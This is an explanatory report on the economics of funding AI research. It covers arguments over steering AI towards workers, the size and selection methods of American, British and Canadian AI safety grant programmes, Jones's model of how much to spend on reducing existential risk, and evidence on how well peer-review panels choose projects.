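An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke from a factory. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to charge for, such as a published research result. Either can make a project worthwhile for society but unprofitable for the company that could carry it out.

Suppose an AI company has one free research team. The team could develop a test for whether a model will help users break into computer systems, or it could make the company's model better at programming. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

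| | Safety project | Capabilities project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain to the company | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Gain to four rival companies | 1.6 | 0 |
| Gain to the public | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Company's profit without a grant | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net gain to society | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The safety project is worth twice as much to society, but the company would lose $400,000 on it. A $400,000 grant would only let the company break even, and the team could earn $500,000 by working on capabilities instead. The grant must therefore be at least $900,000, which is the safety project's $1 million cost, minus the $600,000 the company gains from it, plus the $500,000 profit it gives up elsewhere.

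The grant moves money from taxpayers to the company, so it isn't itself a loss to society. Switching to the safety project adds $1 million of value, so the policy is worthwhile if raising the tax, running the agency and writing the applications cost less than that. A university team with no product to sell would need the full $1 million.

If the company stood to gain $1.6 million from the safety test instead of $600,000, it would develop the test anyway, and a grant would only add to its profits. The agency can't see these figures, and an applicant has an incentive to understate its gain. This makes it hard to measure additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant.

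The five companies could also pay for the test together. They would gain $2.2 million between them, more than twice its cost, but each would do best if the others paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests solving this with a law requiring AI companies to insure themselves jointly, which would in effect force them into a shared safety research programme. But the paper still describes public grants as essential for exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others.

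### The case that companies neglect pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that pro-worker tools should often benefit employers too, since they let the same staff produce more. They ask why companies don't build and buy more of these tools.

Part of Acemoglu and colleagues' explanation is that automation lets companies cut rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. In an invented example, a company's output is worth $100 million, of which workers receive $60 million and owners $40 million. A new machine makes some skilled workers replaceable, so total pay falls to $45 million. The machine is slightly worse than the people it replaces, so output falls to $97 million, but the owners now receive $52 million. They gain $12 million even though the company has become less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo which found that companies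 aim automation at tasks where workers earn such rents. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, because a tool that makes staff more valuable also strengthens the staff's bargaining position.

Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build automation software and sell it to large businesses, and a pro-worker tool might compete with it. Start-ups favour automation too, because they often build on the big companies' systems and hope to sell to them. This is the self-reinforcing lead in the 2012 model, and the part of the argument that best supports temporary research grants.

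Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities. They think this ambition influences what researchers and funders pursue, regardless of what the market would reward. They admit that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change it.

The evidence that companies underinvest is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call it anecdotal and note that no authoritative estimates exist. They wrote that the failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in the abstract of the version published by the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution. They wrote only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment" in the abstract of their working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

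In one of their own examples, a company acted unprompted. Food couriers in China have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. A delivery platform added a tool that converts speech to text and back, and these couriers' customer reviews caught up with those of other couriers. The platform needed no research grant to build the tool, though one case can't show that the market provides enough of them.

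They also consider whether companies see little point in tools for workers because AI is expected to do most jobs within a few years. They themselves doubt that AGI is close. If they are wrong, a pro-worker research programme could spend years on tools for jobs that machines then take over.

### The objections of Gans, the Economic Innovation Group and Smith

The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology that makes incomes more equal, but objects that nobody can tell which technology will do that. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people a skill therefore expands what they can do but also lowers the price of that skill.

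Gans's best example is education. Reading and writing once earned a few people a good living, until universal schooling ended that advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues say that technologies that spread expertise in this way have mixed effects on workers. They count only one of their five types of technology, the type that creates new tasks for people, as clearly pro-worker. Gans argues that schooling would also have mixed effects by that standard.

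Acemoglu and colleagues reply to this in their 2026 paper, noting that technologies outside their definition can still be good for society. They could therefore accept that schooling has mixed effects on workers and support it anyway. But a grant panel would still struggle to use the definition. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues call an AI teaching aid pro-worker because it would help teachers do more sophisticated work. Gans replies that the same tool might let less qualified people teach, which would put it in the mixed category.

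Gans also asks what the market is failing to price, as it failed to price the damage from fossil fuel pollution. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took up his point in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) and added that businesses know more than planners about which technologies will prove useful. Its example is cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

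The argument about rents is a partial answer to Gans, since it identifies a gain to owners that is not a gain to society. But research grants would do little to change the owners' incentive. An employer who wants to weaken its staff's bargaining position would still prefer the automation tool even if a grant had paid for a pro-worker one. Changes to taxes and public purchasing affect that choice more directly.

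*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, a paper from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, sets out what officials would need to know to steer AI towards workers. They would have to forecast whether employers will use a tool to help staff or replace them, how much more productive it will make the business, and how many jobs will appear at suppliers and customers. Even inventors can find it hard to foresee how their work will be used. The paper notes that Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses for it several years later. Officials would also have to guess which later inventions depend on a tool. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced many American women who worked as operators, yet they led to the digital switches on which modern communications rely.

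EIG accepts that governments direct research through grants and that public money helped to create the early internet and mRNA vaccines. It distinguishes this from steering because officials who review grant applications don't ask how an invention will affect the demand for labour. That distinction helps the case for a safety funder more than it helps Acemoglu's, because his reviewers would have to ask that question.

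The economics writer Noah Smith made a similar case on his blog Noahpinion, in *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*. He argues that someone in 1870 who knew that cars, electricity and telephones were coming could only have guessed which of them would raise wages, even with today's economic methods. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, and six years later there was a global shortage of them. Smith accepts that experiments had found AI making workers in several fields more capable, but such experiments can't show whether employers will then hire more or fewer of these workers. He concludes that an expert panel would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random, and he would rather strengthen unions and the welfare state.

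The dispute resumed in July 2026, when a group of economists called for institutions to steer AI in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society". Acemoglu helped revise the statement and signed it. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution replied that nobody had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Smith refused to sign. He asked who would do the steering, and pointed out that employment rates among young and prime-age Americans were about the same as before ChatGPT (Noahpinion, *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*).

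Acemoglu agrees with some of this. In an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he said there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed. He wants to redirect AI before large losses occur, so the absence of losses so far doesn't refute him. But his case then depends on a forecast, which Smith says economists can't supply.

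Acemoglu and colleagues have better answers on method. They concede that it is hard to target pro-worker technology in general, so they suggest starting with health care and education, where the government already pays much of the costs. They would also use prizes, so that competition determines who gets the money. They point out that the American tax code taxes companies more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to replace them. If that is right, the present direction of AI is partly the result of government policy, and leaving that policy unchanged would continue to influence it. This is an argument for changing the tax code, and only indirectly one for a research agency.

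Smith's warning about random rewards is also a weaker objection to grants than to bans. If a panel wrongly funds a tool for nurses, taxpayers lose the money and some researchers lose a few years, but nobody may ever find out what the tool could have done if a regulator wrongly forbids it.

### The same objections applied to safety

The requirement to show a clear market failure is much easier to meet when the goal is safety. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even though they had no part in the sale of the model. That harm is an externality, like pollution. Smith rejects steering for the sake of jobs, but in the same post he calls AI a very severe security threat on which governments must act.

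Economic theory gives further reasons to expect too little safety research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the AI market as having high fixed costs, low costs for each extra customer, and strong network effects (a product gains value as more people use it). It says that companies in other highly competitive markets with these features have tended to underinvest in safety. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the claim rested on analogy.

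*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a more recent test of how people behave in a simplified race to develop AI, in which unsafe choices brought greater speed and higher payoffs. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was set at 0.9. Making developers bear more of the risk may therefore not be enough to slow them down. But the participants were recruits in a game, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, insurers and a reputation to consider.

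Companies have their own reasons to make their products safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies will pay for a safer model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit.

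Tsoy's model covers toxic language, bad advice and other routine failures, but not catastrophic risks. It suggests that a public funder should be wary of paying to make chatbots more dependable for customers, because companies will do much of that work anyway. The case for grants is stronger where the work benefits competitors or people who aren't customers, or where a safeguard makes the product worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stronger safeguards can reduce a system's usefulness, and that filtering a model's inputs and outputs takes extra computing power. The developer loses sales or has higher costs as a result.

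A gap in company research isn't enough reason to fund something. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says funders should also consider how promising the approach is, whether it could do harm, and which institutions are best placed to pursue it. It suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do.

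Foresight is a smaller problem for a safety panel, which doesn't have to predict wages or hiring. It can ask whether a project would show that a model helps novices make weapons, and researchers can check the answer by experiment before the grant ends. But the panel can't know whether a method that works on today's models will work on models three years from now. The NIH faces similar uncertainty when it funds basic biology.

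Gans's complaint about definitions also applies in part. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest or making it more accurate, and greater accuracy is an advance in capabilities. The paper recommends that researchers report how their work affects general capabilities as well as safety, and that they look for methods that improve safety more than ordinary progress would. A funder could put both requirements in its application forms, which would be more workable than asking whether a tool will raise the value of human expertise.

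Grants would do little to correct one market failure. In Gan's model, three companies race for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. They go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to capabilities research, set to serve their joint interests, would lengthen this to 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common limit. If every company instead had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, five times the starting share, the probability would fall only to 53.6%.

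These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that safety research has steeply diminishing returns. Under that assumption, five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. A more productive research programme would do better. But safety researchers also need time with each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each one. A grant agency can't lengthen that time by hiring more researchers.

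## What governments spend on AI safety research, and how much would be enough

Several governments already give grants for AI safety research, but their programmes are small and recent. So far there is more evidence of scientists' demand for the grants than of what the grants achieve. None of the programmes aims at the worker-friendly AI that Acemoglu described to the Senate.

### American grants

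The NSF ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked philanthropies. The NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could each receive up to $800,000 for up to three years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF to pass on to researchers.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme asked for rigorous evidence, from experiments or mathematical proof, that a system would stay safe in realistic and difficult conditions. Good results on a fixed set of test cases were not enough.

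The NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Many concern machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team set out to build a monitor that intervenes when a self-driving car or home robot is about to do something dangerous. Researchers at the University of Virginia proposed to test driving software with rare but realistic situations that make it fail. Only two of the 11 projects deal mainly with systems that generate text or other sequences. All of this counts as AI safety research, but methods for making self-driving cars safer may be little help with chatbots that deceive their users.

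The NSF has since archived the programme. The programme's page links to a list of awards but has no assessment of what they achieved, and the longest projects from 2023 are only now ending.

The NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in fiscal year 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, so the 11 awards came to about 1.4% of the total. The agency also funds "trustworthy AI" through other programmes, so the real share for safety is higher. It now spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*. The agency replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order of September 2026.

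The NSF's newer effort is AI Forge, which it developed with DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The programme began with three subjects from the White House's AI Action Plan: interpretability, resistance to deliberate attack, and control (keeping a model within authorised limits). DARPA (2026) wants the research to complement companies' own work and to reduce the technical risk enough that companies will invest in these subjects themselves.

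AI Forge chooses projects quickly. Each university may submit one proposal per round, with a five-page summary. A governing council picks teams to present at a "pitch day" and then selects the winners, who have 12 months to produce results. First-round projects could cost up to $1.5 million each, plus computing power, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. DARPA had earlier suggested a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more.

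A Department of War press release, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts the programme at $40 million but doesn't say over how many years. That would fund 26 projects at the first round's maximum price, if none of it went on administration. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, so there would be far more interested universities than funded projects.

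GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, so there are no results to judge yet. The second round adds a fourth subject, assurance, which includes how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts (GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* has the full list). Some of the other problems are specifically military, such as continuing a mission after an enemy has compromised its AI.

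### The American centre's budget: $10 million or $55 million?

In its spending law for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only the $10 million is the centre's own budget. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* explains this split with quotations from the congressional statement, and a letter from House members, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), gives the same figures.

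The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The separate House bill that would establish it in law would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the work would cost.

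The centre mostly tests models itself and is not a grant agency. Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. These ratios imply a British budget of between $60 million and $80 million a year.

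### British and Canadian grants

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), does its own research and also runs several grant schemes. One of them, Systemic AI Safety Grants, funds work on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that are starting to rely on AI. The scheme received over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Fewer than 7% of applications succeeded, and the awards totalled at most £4 million.

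A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. AISI explicitly asks for research that would not happen without the grant.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, about $36 million. The funders include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several charities, and AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

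AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, which an NIH study section would not do. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants averaging £450,000. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, compared with 13% for NIH project grants in 2025. But more than half of the shortlisted applicants won a grant, and most of those not shortlisted had not yet written a full proposal.

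One of the grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, the safety grant will also have funded an advance in capabilities.

The institute promised to open another round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. An unreliable funder may be worse than a small one for researchers deciding whether to move into the field and for universities deciding whether to hire them.

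Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder modelled partly on DARPA, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It relies on a programme director rather than a study section. It aims to combine AI with mathematical models of the world so that software can prove that an AI system running a power grid, for example, will stay within agreed limits. The programme is a large bet on one approach, and its proofs won't guarantee safety if nobody can model the relevant part of the world accurately enough.

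In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year. The money supports government work and outside research, part of it through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Both Canadian bodies and ARIA also contributed to the Alignment Project, so adding up all the advertised budgets would count some money twice.

| Programme | Money | Demand | Awards | Selection |
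| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million planned over two years | — | 11 for $10.9 million | NSF grant competition |
| AI Forge (US) | $40 million, period not stated | 129 institutions taking part | None listed yet | Short proposal, then a pitch to a governing council |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | At most £4 million | Over 300 applications | 20 | Open competition |
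| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27 million | Over 800 applications | 60 | Shortlist, help from staff, then expert review |

### How the sums compare

These sums are small compared with federal spending on AI research, which Acemoglu and his colleagues put at nearly $3 billion a year. A generous count of American safety spending would include all $40 million of AI Forge in a single year, all $55 million of NIST's AI work, and a year of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems at its planned rate. The total would be $105 million, or 3.5% of the $3 billion. Without NIST's work, which is mostly not grants, the share would be 1.7%.

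Those figures still mix different years and leave out safety projects inside general AI programmes. But the $105 million total is less than the NIH spends in a day, so the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion that governments spend little on AI safety research.

Philanthropic funding is on a similar scale to these public programmes. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical safety research. That is as much as AI Forge, and Coefficient Giving does not need Congress to approve its spending.

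Company spending is harder to establish because much of companies' safety work is part of building and selling a product. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received that share. A public funder therefore can't rely on companies' announcements to find the gaps in their research that it hopes to fill.

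### Jones's calculation

None of these comparisons shows how much a government ought to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate an amount from the value that governments already place on saving lives. He considers only the danger that AI kills everyone, not its effects on wages or the quality of jobs. His calculation covers any spending that reduces this danger, of which research grants would be only a part.

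American agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones also draws a comparison with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit its spread, though Jones does not claim this was the right amount.

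In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar of it does no more good than a dollar of consumption. That gives a simple formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v. The right-hand side is then 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

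But η and δ both change as spending rises, because the easiest reductions come first. Jones therefore assumes a curve for the risk:

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−as)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction that money could ever remove, and a measures how well the money works. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, and half of that is removable. A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and the danger arrives in ten years, which together make a equal to 6.93.

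The value of life also needs adjusting. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones takes a quarter off the 180, then discounts the rest by about 1% a year for the ten-year wait. The result is 122. The best level of spending is then the solution of:

e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − s)² = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side rises with spending because each further reduction in risk takes more money. The right side falls because people have less to live on, so each further dollar they give up matters more to them. Both sides equal about 3 when s is 0.158. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

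He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Main case | Lower value | Best spending | Higher value | Best spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Fraction of the risk that is removable | 50% | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
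| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, as the third row shows, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the benefit. The biggest increase, which is not shown in the table, comes from counting future people. The main case values only people alive now, and adding an equal number of future people would raise the best amount to 29.5%.

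Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

### Which assumption matters most

These amounts seem too high when checked against Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 a person.

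The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The model measures income and spending per decade, but the value of life in years of consumption. Using the same units for both means dividing the 4.23 in the equation by ten. The first dollar spent on safety then brings only 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend in Jones's main case is zero.

The answer now depends above all on the size of the risk. With the units corrected and everything else unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At a risk of 5% the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is 15.8%, the figure Jones found for a risk of 1%. In a survey that Jones cites, Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the risk, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These answers are opinions, and the researchers weren't all thinking of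 the next ten years. But for a government that believed them, the best amount in the model would still be very large, while for one that believed the risk was 1% it would be zero.

How much risk the spending would remove matters almost as much, and there is even less evidence about it. If the risk is 5%, the best amount to spend falls to zero when spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 28% of the removable risk. No country has ever spent even a thousandth of its annual GDP on AI safety, so any estimate of how much risk that spending would remove is a guess.

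Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios. For the United States that would be roughly $290 billion, six times the NIH's budget. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact right number.

A research agency would be far smaller than that, and a break-even test suits it better. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A $1 billion research programme would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.4 million. Preventing smaller accidents or attacks would be an extra benefit. Someone still has to judge whether the research would reduce the risk by even that much, but they don't have to guess what trillions of dollars would achieve. The research might not reduce the risk at all, because it could fail or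 companies might never use it.

The test doesn't depend on putting a high value on future generations either. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists hold that we have strong reason to prevent human extinction because a very large number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley point out that democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

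### A third of the research budget

Another way to set the amount is as a share of total AI research spending. In a 2024 *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

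For the federal government, a third of $3 billion would be $1 billion a year, about ten times the generous count above. The NSF's share would be more than $230 million, over 20 times what it planned to spend each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. But meeting the one-third target would still take only about 0.003% of GDP, roughly 1/290 of Jones's 1%.

Bengio and his co-authors chose the fraction to reflect their priorities and did not derive it from the size of the risk or the quality of the available projects. Safety spending would rise automatically with spending on capabilities, which is an advantage, but a funder could reach a third by counting more of its existing projects as safety research. This could easily happen with projects like the self-driving car ones, which the NSF could have put under either heading. The target would also bring in much more money from companies than from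 government, because companies spend far more on AI.

### How fast the field could absorb the money

If Congress appropriated $1 billion for AI safety grants next year, the agency would struggle to spend it well. Recent competitions give a rough idea of how much researchers could use. At the average award, funding every shortlisted proposal to the Alignment Project would have cost £45 million instead of £27 million. Funding all 800 applications, including those that reviewers thought irrelevant or unworkable, would have cost about £360 million, or nearly $500 million.

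AI Forge gives a similar ceiling. If each of its 129 institutions won a $1.5 million project in both annual rounds, the projects would cost $387 million a year. Many of the same scientists would probably apply to both programmes, so the two totals overlap. Together, they suggest that good proposals could use at most a few hundred million dollars a year in the short run, and perhaps much less.

More money would attract more applicants, and some could start soon. The Alignment Project has funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI, and Silverstein is a theoretical physicist. Established researchers like these need a reason to change subject and time to learn what others have tried, but not a second doctorate. Training new researchers takes longer, since an American PhD usually lasts at least five years and somebody already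 in the field has to supervise it.

An agency can spend money on computing power much faster than on people. A single large experiment can cost as much as several salaries, and AI agents can now run some experiments themselves. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and judge whether the results mean anything.

Government bodies that do their own research also have difficulty recruiting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts the American centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Ten times the budget would pay for more posts, but the centre would still have to find people willing to take them.

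The NIH's history shows the danger of increasing a research budget rapidly and then stopping. Congress doubled the agency's budget between 1998 and 2003. Universities responded by building laboratories and hiring scientists, who needed grants of their own. When the budget stopped growing, the success rate for project grants fell from about 30% to about 20% within a few years. Many of the young scientists who had entered the field during the boom spent their time competing for money.

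That doubling required growth of about 15% a year. At the same pace, a safety budget of $100 million would take more than 16 years to reach $1 billion, which is too slow if dangerous systems arrive within the ten years that Jones assumes. At 50% a year, it would take just under six years. An agency could start by funding strong proposals that existing programmes have had to reject, and put part of the early money into fellowships and computing. Congress could help by promising the money several years ahead, so that a university that hires a safety researcher in the second year can expect grants to be available in the fifth.

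## How peer-review panels choose projects

The NIH and the Alignment Project both turn down most of their applications, so what an agency gets for its money depends heavily on which proposals it funds. The NIH's study sections have scored proposals for decades, so researchers can check how well the panels choose, but AI safety funders have no comparable record.

### Whether scores predict results

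In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of whether panels' scores predict what research produces. They took 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008, and compared each grant's score with the number of papers that acknowledged it, citations to those papers and patents that drew on the work. The scores were percentiles, so a grant with a score of 5 had done better than about 95% of the applications that the same panel reviewed that year.

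Li and Agha found that a grant scoring about 10 percentile points worse than another produced on average 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers that ranked among the most cited 0.1% in their year. They compared grants from the same panel and year, and allowed for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers had noticed something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. Reviewers "do on average have a clue", the economist Lars Lefgren told Science News in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

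The data covered only grants that the NIH had funded, so they can't show whether the panels rejected better work. They also included many grants whose scores would give them little chance of funding today. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) therefore reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better. Among these, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants that scored 2 or better stood out from the rest, but neighbouring scores between 3 and 20 were indistinguishable. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

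Fang and colleagues also imagined an agency that could afford only half of these grants and chose them by score. A grant that ended up in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the agency had chosen at random.

Both results can be right because citations vary so much. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant had 291 citations and the median grant had 116, with a standard deviation of 574. Fang and colleagues estimated that a grant that scored 15 earned about 96 fewer citations than one that scored 5. That difference is little help in predicting which of two grants will do better. But an agency that makes thousands of awards would gain a good deal by funding the applications with better scores, since good and bad luck largely cancel out. In a programme with 60 awards, like the Alignment Project, luck could easily hide the difference.

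### Whether reviewers agree with each other

A score can't be accurate if it depends mostly on who happened to read the application. Researchers check for this by measuring reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Reliability is 1 if it makes no difference who reviews the applications, and 0 if the scores are random.

The most pessimistic estimate of reviewer agreement comes from Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, who recreated NIH panels to watch them work. They gave 43 experienced reviewers 25 real cancer proposals, all of which the NIH had eventually funded. In 2018 they reported that the reviewers' initial scores showed no agreement. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a list of weaknesses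 into a score.

Discussion leads reviewers on the same panel to agree, but different panels can still reach different views of the same proposals. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides for the NIH by Carnes and Pier (2017), uses a measure of agreement on which 0.8 counts as reliable. Agreement rose from 0.08 before the meeting to 0.67 within each panel afterwards, but it was about −0.05 between panels that had discussed the same proposals.

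Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this doesn't make peer review arbitrary. All 25 proposals were good enough to win a grant, so reviewers had little difference in quality to detect. The sample was also small, and the data were consistent with a single-reviewer reliability of up to 0.14. When they looked at the full range of applications, including 2,076 to the NIH, reliability was above 0.6.

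*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, another study of biomedical applications, found the same pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less.

Adding reviewers would make scores more reliable, but an agency would need a lot of them. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, asked 412 scientists to review 48 R01 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. The study probably underestimates reliability across the NIH's full range of proposals, because its proposals came from scientists who eventually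 won the grant and its reviewers did not meet.

A rough calculation shows what such figures mean for an agency that funds 13% of its applications, as the NIH did in 2025. It assumes that the applications' quality and the reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, and that reviewers share no biases.

| Reliability of the average score | Share of awards that go to the best 13% of applications |
| --- | --- |
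| 0 (a lottery) | 13% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 57% |

Even at 0.6, more than 40% of awards go to applications outside the best 13%. Most of these applications are still good, because large errors are rare. Peer review can therefore be much better than chance and still feel like a lottery to a strong applicant.

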